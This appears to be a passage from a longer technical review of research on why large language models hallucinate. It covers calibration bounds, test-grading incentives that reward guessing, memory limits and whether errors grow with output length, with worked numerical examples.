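The preprint *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves a different kind of theorem, one from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for getting people to reveal what they know. Karpowicz treats the parts of a model, such as the attention heads that pass information between tokens, as bidders in an auction. Each bidder reports what it knows, the model combines the reports into an answer, and an internal account charges or credits each bidder for its contribution.

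Karpowicz wants this process to have four properties:

- **Truthfulness.** Each part does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others report.
- **Conservation.** The charges and credits add up to zero, which Karpowicz interprets as a ban on creating information from nothing.
- **Participation.** No part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- **Optimality.** The model gives the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

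By the theorem, no process can have all four when the parts share a relevant fact, so that the value of one part's report depends on whether the others report it too. This holds even if the parts don't disagree.

Suppose two parts know the same fact, and an answer containing it is worth 1. The best answer is worth 0 if neither part reports the fact, 1 if one does, and still 1 if both do. The interaction between the reports is the value with both, minus the value with each one alone, plus the value with neither:

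1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

If the parts know different facts worth 1 each, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

A nonzero interaction prevents the account from balancing. Under Karpowicz's assumptions, truthfulness and optimality leave only one adjustable payment for each part, and that payment can't depend on the part's own report. With two parts, the adjustable payments therefore add up to a function of the first report plus a function of the second, and any such sum has an interaction of zero. But the account balances only if their sum has the same interaction as the value of the best answer, which here is −1.

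With more than two parts, the obstacle appears only if all of them share a fact. If three parts share facts only in pairs, the payments can still balance, because each part's payment can depend on the reports of the other two.

The proof also assumes that the parts hold independent knowledge, which Karpowicz says is usually too strong for real networks. He gives two further theorems for other settings. In one, the parts report probabilities, and the account fails to balance when they disagree about the token that actually occurs. In the other, he adds up the scores that the parts of a transformer give to each token and finds that the combined answer's confidence always exceeds what his account assigns to the parts. But dividing the model into parts differently changes the size of this excess without changing the output, so the excess can't show whether an answer is true.

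Karpowicz writes that the recurring obstruction is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". He uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. In one of his examples, a model is asked about the outcome of trade talks when it has information that the talks took place but not about how they ended. It could reply that the two countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find this reply unsatisfying, but it is true and uses all the information the model has.

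### What happens to the argument when the window is finite

The diagonal argument treats the whole answer as a single output and compares it with the truth, so it doesn't depend on language models writing one token at a time. A program that drafted a complete answer and revised it repeatedly would still have its own row in the table, and so would one of the non-autoregressive systems that LeCun favours. The argument would also apply to a search engine or a chess program that was expected to answer every possible question. Karpowicz's main theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a model writes either, because it concerns how a model combines knowledge from its parts into an answer.

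The diagonal argument also does not assume that a model forgets anything, since it covers programs with unlimited memory. Xu and colleagues' theorems do not apply to a model with a finite window, because they require infinitely many possible questions and only finitely many different prompts fit in the window. If each prompt has a correct answer, a finite table could hold all the answers, and a program that stored the table would never hallucinate. No one could build such a table because it would be too large and finding the answers would take too much work, but computability theory ignores both limits.

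The same applies to the birthday that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times. The birthdays of everyone alive would fit in a table of a few tens of gigabytes at most, and a computer could look one up in a fraction of a second. Computability theory gives no reason why a model would get such a question wrong.

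## The view that hallucination comes from missing knowledge and from how models are graded

If the training data never mentions a person's birthday, a model can't know it, no matter how large its context window is or how fast it computes. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in the peer-reviewed paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model trained to match real text will make up facts of this kind at a rate close to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In 2025, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang extended the proof and argued that later training doesn't remove these made-up facts because most tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

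### Counting what the training data missed

Suppose a training set contains ten mentions of birthdays: five of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two people who appear nowhere else. Two of the ten mentions are one-offs, so the singleton rate is 20%. (The rate counts mentions, not people. Half of the four people appear only once.)

Alan Turing devised a method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, that uses this 20% to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next mention will be of someone who isn't in the data yet. The method works because an eleventh mention from the same source would be of a new person exactly when that person appeared once among all eleven. The mentions come in random order, so each of the eleven is equally likely to be last, and the chance that the last one is of a new person equals the expected share of one-offs among the eleven. With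 a large data set, one extra mention makes almost no difference to this share. For a million mentions, the Good–Turing estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing from it. The theorem doesn't imply that models get these one-off facts wrong, since an ideal model could memorise all of them.

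### What calibration requires

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to language models by grouping together all the statements to which a model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives to each group equals that group's share of real text.

If the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often in text, a training set with about 1,600 mentions would cover about 800 of them. About 320 of the mentions, again 20%, would be of birthdays that appear only once. Suppose a model gives each of the 800 known birthdays a probability of 1/1,000 and divides the remaining 0.2 evenly among the 365 possible dates for each of the other 200 people. Each of these 73,000 possible statements then gets a probability of 1/365,000.

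This model is calibrated because the known birthdays make up 80% of both its output and real text, and statements about the other 200 people make up the other 20%. But only one in 365 of its statements about those 200 people is true, so it generates a false birthday 19.9% of the time.

A model that only repeated the 800 known birthdays would never be wrong, but those birthdays would make up 100% of its output instead of 80%, so its miscalibration would be 0.2.

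Calibration is a poor measure of how useful a model is. A model that gave all 365,000 possible statements the same probability would be calibrated, but almost everything it generated would be false. This definition of calibration also differs from token-level calibration. Old trigram models were well calibrated at predicting the next word, but they rarely produced plausible falsehoods because most of their output was gibberish.

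### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

The theorem assumes ideal training data, in which every document is true and contains at most one fact. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, and nobody could work out whether that is true from other people's lunches.

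Let n be the number of training documents. Let s measure how rare true statements are, so that there are at most e⁻ˢ true statements for every false one. Then for any training method, with probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n).

Suppose a million training documents report lunches, half of the reports appear only once, and there are a million false reports for every true one. For 99% confidence, γ is 0.01, which makes the third term 0.0003 and the last 0.0062. At least 49.3% of the lunches a perfectly calibrated model reports are therefore false.

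The result also requires regularity, meaning that, given the training data, all the statements that haven't appeared must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in real text. Birthdays aren't regular, because learning one person's birthday rules out 364 other dates for that person. They also aren't sparse enough, because with 364 false dates for each true one, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is far larger than a singleton rate of 0.20. The formula therefore gives no information about birthdays at 99% confidence.

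Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound cannot be improved much in general. A program that memorises the training facts and otherwise picks unseen statements at random can be almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinate at a rate no higher than the singleton rate.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. It predicts many false reports about people's lunches but doesn't require any arithmetic errors, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. It doesn't require made-up book titles either, since publishers and authors mention most books many times.

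### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound in their 2025 preprint by comparing generation with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

In their test, half of the statements are true ones drawn from real text, and half are false ones drawn evenly from all the false statements. Any language model can act as the judge. If there are E false statements in all, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. With V valid statements,

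generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ.

Here δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their share of real text.

The world of 1,000 people has 364,000 false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The judge accepts the 800 known birthdays. It rejects every date for the other 200 people, because each has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The judge is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 true statements, which is 20% of one half of the test and 10% of the whole. The formula gives a generation error of at least 0.20 − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

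The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error.

The other mistake is to reject true statements. Suppose the rejected true statements make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model must also give a total probability of about 20% to all rejected statements, true and false. Very little of this can go to the true ones and the rest goes to falsehoods, because there are only V true ones and each gets at most 1/E.

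By the same argument, a type of model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones for some reason other than missing facts will also generate errors. One example is the trigram model that couldn't choose between "her mind" and "his mind."

For questions with arbitrary answers, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with 99% probability, where N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples about birthdays. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055, and the third is 0.0050. A perfectly calibrated model therefore gets at least 18.9% of birthday questions wrong. An ideal calibrated model could keep its error rate just under 20%, so the two bounds almost meet. With only a million examples, the third term is 0.118, and the lower bound falls to 7.7%.

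These rates apply if users ask about each birthday as often as the training data mentions it. If they ask mostly about obscure people, a model that guesses will be wrong more often.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If writers decline to answer a certain question 30% of the time, a calibrated model also declines 30% of the time, and if it doesn't know the answer, it guesses the other 70%.

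### Why pretraining favours calibration

Suppose that, in the same world, a cautious model gave the known birthdays a total probability of 0.95 instead of 0.80. It would state a false birthday only about 5% of the time. But the other birthdays make up 20% of real text, and it would give them too little probability. If it moved to 0.80, its average log loss would fall by

0.8 ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.14.

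So training that minimises log loss pushes the model from a hallucination rate of 5% to one of 20%.

Kalai and colleagues show that this happens in general. They multiply the probabilities of all the accepted statements by some factor and rescale so that everything sums to 1. When the factor is 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to this factor has size δ. If δ isn't zero, a slightly larger or smaller factor would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end training with a small δ.

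Kalai and Vempala support this with a chart from OpenAI of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and afterwards it matched less well. This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the chart shows calibration on multiple-choice answers and the theory is about calibration over generated statements. They acknowledge that their measure would be impractical to compute for many models.

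### When the data fit several models equally well

Under both theorems, a model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. In *No Free Lunch* (ICLR 2025), Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) instead ask whether any learning method can guarantee a generator that doesn't hallucinate. They prove that training data alone can't provide this guarantee, even if all of it is true and the learner has only two models to choose from.

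A learner can go wrong even when only two models fit the training data. Suppose one model gives a stranger's birth month as May and the other gives it as June. The data don't show which is correct, so whichever model the learner picks could be wrong.

Wu and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if the learner can assume the facts follow a sufficiently simple pattern. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of statements for which the assumed patterns allow every combination of true and false.

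If eligibility to vote depends on a minimum age, no choice of that age lets a younger person vote but not an older one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and a few examples are enough to narrow down the minimum age. People's birthdays can fall on any combination of dates, so their VC dimension grows with the number of people.

### Tests that reward guessing

The training that follows pretraining is partly meant to reduce false statements, but even after this training, DeepSeek-V3 made up three dates for Kalai's birthday.

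Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday then has a higher expected score (1/365) than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined for the preprint used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for declining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide, "I don't know" could still score below an answer with false details.

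Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 and makes 30 false statements on average. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores will choose the one that guesses.

It is trivial to prove that guessing maximises the expected score, but no theorem can establish that this is why real models still hallucinate, because that is a claim about how companies develop them. The preprint *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies another source of the same pressure. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure. New scoring rules for tests wouldn't remove this preference.

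### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)c

if it answers. This is above zero when c is less than p/(1 − p). To make answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above some threshold t, the examiner therefore sets

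c = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for declining. The table applies the rule to the 100 questions above.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score if the model guesses | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
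| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

An equivalent rule gives t points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. Penalties like these are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing that each question state the penalty, in what they call an open rubric, and that the main tests adopt this rubric. A separate test for hallucination would have little effect if every other test still rewarded guessing.

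The *Nature* paper reports a test of this with four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The test included a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. With ordinary questions and no penalty, the remedy reduced false answers but also lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. With the open rubric, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

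The experiment supports penalties more clearly than it supports announcing them. With a penalty of 1, the remedy raised all four scores even when the questions didn't mention the penalty. With a penalty of 0, the researchers changed the remedy to have the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the small gains in that case don't come from abstention.

Announcing the penalty helped the models without the remedy. GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even though the questions stated the rule. They were badly overconfident, since they would have scored higher by declining every question.

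### Answering only what the model knows

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are models that have only been pretrained. Their example is a program that could answer the questions covered by a database of facts and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. If the database entries are true, the program never gives a false answer.

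In the world of 1,000 people, the program would answer only 80% of the birthday questions and decline the rest. It is also not calibrated as a generator of text, because real text states birthdays for the other 200 people and the program never does. If the generation error is zero, the inequality for judging statements requires δ to be at least about 0.197.

Users of a chatbot probably don't mind this loss, because they want true answers rather than a faithful sample of what people write. A model that matches real text poorly can still judge accurately how likely its answers are to be right. The scoring rule with a threshold rewards this judgment, since a model can follow the rule well only if it can tell whether its chance of being right is above t.

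### Objections and replies

The strength of Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on their assumptions about regularity. The preprint *Innovation* (2026) points out that if unseen statements are equally likely to be true but can occur in text at different rates, the correction for sparsity grows with the size of the training set. For birthdays, the bound becomes vacuous after about 364 training statements. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that this weaker version is useful only when facts are extremely sparse. Their bound for regular probabilities doesn't have this problem, and neither does the 2025 bound for questions, which assumes that the answers are random and independent.

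Real facts often overlap or follow from each other. For example, a report that Alexa Wilkins ate at Salumeria on Tuesday implies that she has been there. Kalai and Vempala concede that such connections, or documents with several facts, might allow a lower hallucination rate than their bound. But Kalai and colleagues expect a higher rate if the training data contains errors.

In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. They are replying to the hope that search engines and larger models will eliminate hallucination by making accuracy perfect. When a search finds nothing, a model still gains from guessing under right-or-wrong grading.

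Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a weakness, because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to decline to answer when a test's instructions include a penalty, and still guess when an ordinary user asks the same question.

### Facts that a small memory confuses

Models have often invented references to books and articles, although most publications appear many times in the training data. This is consistent with a low singleton rate, because the theorem gives only a minimum for the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

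In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, a peer-reviewed ICML paper, Guo and Li (2026) explain how such a store can fail. They argue that missing knowledge can't explain why a model that is free to decline to answer makes confident errors. So they assume that the model has seen every fact and only has to tell facts from non-facts, but has too little memory to store all the facts exactly.

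Suppose a million bank accounts have random 16-digit numbers, and a program must output its confidence that a given number belongs to a real account. Storing the list exactly takes about 35 bits per account. A program with less memory could store only a short code for each number, computed from its digits. It would still accept every real number, but it would also accept any false number whose code matched a real number's.

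Guo and Li prove how much memory a given level of error requires when facts are very rare among the possible statements. Let μ_F be the distribution of the program's confidence scores on facts, and μ_N the distribution on non-facts. The memory needed per fact is about

KL(μ_F‖μ_N) bits,

with base-2 logarithms. For a program that accepts every fact and a share ε of non-facts, this comes to log₂(1/ε). If it wrongly accepts 1% of false account numbers, it needs 6.6 bits per account. If it accepts one in a million, it needs 19.9.

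The program could also save memory by forgetting some facts, but it would have to forget many to save much. To reduce wrong acceptances from 1% to one in a million while still using 6.6 bits per account, it would have to reject about 62% of the real numbers.

When errors are measured by log loss, a program with limited memory does best by giving every fact the same high confidence and each non-fact either that same confidence or zero. Its confidence therefore can't distinguish some falsehoods from facts. Guo and Li found this tendency in small transformers they trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models they trained further on made-up ID numbers and real ISBNs.

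This complicates the advice that a model should answer only what it knows. No confidence threshold can separate the real account numbers from the false ones that share their codes. A stricter rule for when to decline can reduce false answers only by rejecting more true ones, unless the model uses more memory for these facts or looks them up in an outside source.

The theorem doesn't show how often real models face this problem, since a model with billions of parameters could store a great many account numbers. Guo and Li argue that much less memory is available for any one kind of random fact, because training discourages pure memorisation and the same parameters must also store grammar and other general knowledge.

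### Why the order of writing doesn't matter

Kalai and Vempala's theorem and its 2025 extension concern the probabilities that a model gives to whole statements or answers, so none of these proofs involves errors that build up from token to token. Because of the chain rule, training on the next token has the same objective as training on whole documents. A system that produced a complete answer in one step would face the same bound if it were equally well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala accept that writing from left to right can cause additional errors because of limits on computation.

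The scoring argument depends only on the final answer, so a model that revised its draft ten times would still gain from guessing. Wu and colleagues' theorem is about choosing a generator from data, regardless of the order in which the generator writes. The program in Guo and Li's theorem only returns a confidence score for a statement that someone else supplies.

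## Whether error must grow with the length of the output

LeCun's formula and the quadratic bound both assume a risk of error at each step and derive its effect on a long text. In a language model, that risk results from training. Log loss summed over a text is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the whole text, so training penalises small errors that add up over many tokens. Under some conditions, this penalty is enough to keep errors from growing with length.

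### If the right model is in the class

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a peer-reviewed paper, treat pretraining as imitation learning from recordings alone. They bound the distance between the texts a model generates and real texts, comparing whole texts instead of single tokens. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(p, q) = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²,

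where the sum runs over all possible texts x. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when they have no text in common. The probabilities that p and q give to any event, such as "the text contradicts itself", differ by at most D. In the Canberra example, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and model probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, D is 0.36 and the actual difference is 0.3.

Suppose training chooses among |Π| candidate models, and one of them matches the true distribution exactly. Given n training texts, the candidate with the lowest log loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

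D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The length of the texts doesn't appear in the bound on D. With a billion candidates, a million training texts and 99% confidence, D is at most 0.0071. If real texts never contradict themselves, at most 0.71% of generated texts do, whether they have 100 tokens or 100,000.

Length can still matter indirectly, because n counts texts, not tokens. For a fixed number of training tokens, n shrinks as the texts get longer, and the bound on D² grows in proportion to their length.

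The number of candidates can also depend on length. If a model had separate parameters for each position, ln |Π| would grow with the number of positions. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so this needn't happen, but longer texts may still require a more complicated model. When Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the number of steps in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute the difference to the bracket task, where the network being imitated had to be more complex for longer sequences.

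For a real language model, the bound is far too loose to give an error rate. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, ln |Π| is about 89 billion, and the bound rules nothing out until there are about 180 billion training texts. The bound also assumes that training finds the best candidate. The result is useful because it shows that writing one token at a time doesn't by itself make errors grow with length.

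### Why the quadratic bound doesn't apply

The quadratic bound uses ε, an error rate averaged over steps. In its worst case, a learner with an ε of 0.001 gets the first of 1,000 steps wrong every time. But this learner disagrees with every sequence in its training data. If the class contains a model that agrees with all of them, training on log loss will select that model instead. Log loss is summed over the sequence, so a guaranteed mistake at the first step adds as much to the loss in a sequence of 1,000 steps as in a sequence of ten.

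The proof is simplest for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, so ρ is the same whichever of them is steering. This removes the need to know how the learner behaves in places the expert never visits. If a whole sequence can cost at most R, the learner's extra cost is at most Rρ. Foster and colleagues show that ρ is at most 4D², which gives

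extra cost ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

If each step can add a penalty of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, and the extra penalty grows in proportion to length instead of its square. If R is 1, for example when a reader gives the whole text a single mark, the extra penalty doesn't grow with length. The learner may still fail completely after its first mistake, but the bound limits how often it makes one.

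Human writers don't always choose the same next word, which weakens the guarantee. If each text gets a single score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is still within D of the writers' average, at any length. But if every bad token counts against the model, the number of training texts needed can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the learner may consult the expert during training, as in DAgger.

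### If no model in the class is right

No network exactly matches the distribution of human writing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this kind of mismatch, called misspecification, training on log loss can produce errors that grow with the length of the output, even when a better model is available.

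Suppose each token of a text has only one right value, and training selects one of two imperfect models. Model A is perfect on 999 texts in 1,000, but on the remaining one it gives each right token a probability of only 0.5. Model B gives each right token a probability of 0.9995 in every text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per text of 1,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens with no errors | 99.9% | 60.6% |
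| Texts of 10,000 tokens with no errors | 99.9% | 0.7% |

Model B has a lower log loss than model A at both lengths, because each 1,000-token text that model A fails on adds 693 to its total loss. Training to minimise log loss would therefore produce model B rather than model A, even though model A's reliability doesn't decay with length and model B's decays exponentially, exactly following LeCun's formula with e = 0.0005.

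Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the best model in the class has a squared distance of ε² from the truth, log loss may choose one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, where H is the length, until it reaches a constant. They also prove a matching upper bound. Up to constant factors and with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(chosen) ≤ [ln(|Π|/δ) + ln W ln(1/δ)]/n + (H ln W/δ) × D²(best).

Here W is an upper limit on how many times more probable any token can be in reality than in a candidate model. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The number that multiplies D²(best) is called the approximation ratio. Training several models on separate parts of the data and comparing them removes the division by δ, which leaves a ratio of about H ln W.

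### What a better choice of model costs

The ρ-estimator is a statistical method whose approximation ratio stays constant as the output gets longer. It compares candidate models in pairs. For each text, it takes the ratio of the probabilities the two models give to the whole text and converts it into a score between −1 and 1. A single text can therefore count at most 1 against a model, however low a probability the model gives it. In the example, model A's rare failures no longer outweigh its advantage on the other 999 texts, so the method chooses model A.

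In this example, using a different score in training stops error from growing with length, even though the chosen model still writes one token at a time. The growth therefore comes from how training scores the candidate models.

The ρ-estimator searches for the candidate that does best in its worst comparison with another candidate. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this search impractical compared with minimising log loss. They also study whether a faster method could do as well for simple models that learn weights for fixed features of the text. If certain hidden rules are hard to recover from noisy examples, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, no fast algorithm can achieve a constant ratio for all such models, though a ratio of √H remains possible.

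For a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm that learns K tokens at a time lowers the ratio to about H/K. Blocks of ten tokens would reduce a ratio of 1,000 to about 100. The computing time rises steeply with K, so a developer can improve accuracy with more computation but can't remove the growth without a great deal of it.

Another of their theorems applies to any method that fits one position at a time, including many variations on log loss. For some classes with separate parameters at each position, the ratio must grow in proportion to H, even with unlimited data. But in the proof, the best model's squared distance is 2⁻ᴴ, or about 10⁻³⁰¹ for 1,000 tokens, so an error a thousand times larger would still be negligible. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they leave open whether their measure of misspecification suits the pretraining of language models.

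### A guarantee for k tokens at a time

Cao and Vempala's main theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry information forward in a working memory. The theorem holds even if no model in the class matches the true distribution.

The theorem is about tests that try to tell generated text from real text. A test receives the opening of a real document and the next k tokens, which are either the real continuation or one from the model, and returns yes or no. The test must itself be a recurrent network with at most ℓ nodes and a limited running time. Cao and Vempala prove that training can produce a model for which no such test does well. Averaged over all positions in real documents, the test returns yes at nearly the same rate for both kinds of continuation, with a difference of at most ε. The model needs on the order of

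k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴

nodes, however long the documents are. With k = 100, ℓ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ nodes if the unstated constant is 1.

The proof turns any successful test into an improvement to the model. If a test has an advantage of a, lowering the probability of the blocks of k tokens that it flags reduces the log loss by at least a²/(4k) per token. A slightly larger network can include the test and make this correction. The training procedure therefore increases the size of the network until the next increase lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k). At that point, no test of the permitted size can have an advantage above ε, because the larger network would have used it to lower the loss by more than that. If the starting size is chosen at random from a large enough range, training networks of two sizes is enough with 90% probability. The procedure doesn't require knowing what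 the tests are.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the true distribution, not just on a sample of texts. It also covers only k tokens that the model generates, because the opening always comes from a real document. To cover a whole generated document, k must equal its length, and the required size then grows with the cube of the length. For the numbers above, the bound on running time is much worse, with more than 300,000 digits.

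A model can pass all these tests and still state falsehoods. The tests compare its output with the training text, including any false statements in that text. A test also can't check a fact that it has no room to store. A small network could reject "31 February" as a birthday, but to reject 3 July for Adam Kalai, it would have to store his real birthday. And because ε is an average, a model could write nonsense after a few per cent of openings and still pass.

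Cao and Vempala's own factoring example is consistent with the theorem, although it may seem to contradict it. A test can catch wrong prime factors by multiplying them, so a model that passes has to find the right ones. The model can do this by brute force, because the theorem keeps its size modest but allows its running time to grow exponentially with k.

### Tokens that matter more than others

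Bounds on whole texts don't show where in a text the errors fall. Arbuzov and colleagues divide the tokens into key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key, their model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 are key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%. The probability that the whole text is correct is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.99999⁹⁹⁰, or about 90%. If all 1,000 tokens had an error rate of 1%, the probability would be 0.004%.

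The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because concentrating the errors in ten tokens makes almost no difference at a given length. The average error rate in the first case is only 0.011%, and a model with that rate at every token would also be right about 90% of the time.

Whether error grows with the length of the output depends on how the number of key tokens grows with the text. The table starts from 10 key tokens in 1,000 and leaves out errors at the other tokens.

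| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in 100,000 | Probability of a correct text |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 37% |
| With the logarithm of length | about 17 | 85% |
| None | 10 | 90% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of the last three patterns, since even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Their main evidence is a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But if that share stays at 9% as texts get longer, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the probability of success still decays exponentially. With a 1% error rate at key tokens, it would fall from about 40% at 1,000 tokens to about 0.01% at 10,000. They describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation" and note that nobody has measured its quantities together on one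 benchmark.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

To test whether length alone causes errors, researchers need tasks in which each step stays equally easy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning.

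They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, more than half of its runs would still have had no mistakes after 68 turns.

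Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even when the earlier total was wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the decline. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones that had a chosen error rate. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as they put more errors into the history. They call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

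Larger models were more accurate over long outputs. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes. That drop is reasonable for a program that predicts text, because a page full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes: reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, and the software removed old reasoning from the context, so the models approached each turn afresh. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

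Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's risk of error was the same at every addition, it was about one in 10,000. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Sinha and colleagues present the results as observations about the models of the time, not as properties of transformers.

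### Different errors in the same run

A single accuracy figure can combine several kinds of error. In the single-author preprint *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured three of them separately in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. At each of 400 steps, the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to keep count of the records, add the two numbers, and report whether the code had appeared before.

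The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. On one of them, errors in copying the code and adding the numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data don't exclude a modest rise. The risk of a first mistake in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But the task had become harder, because some codes had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier and there were more old codes to confuse with new ones. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first.

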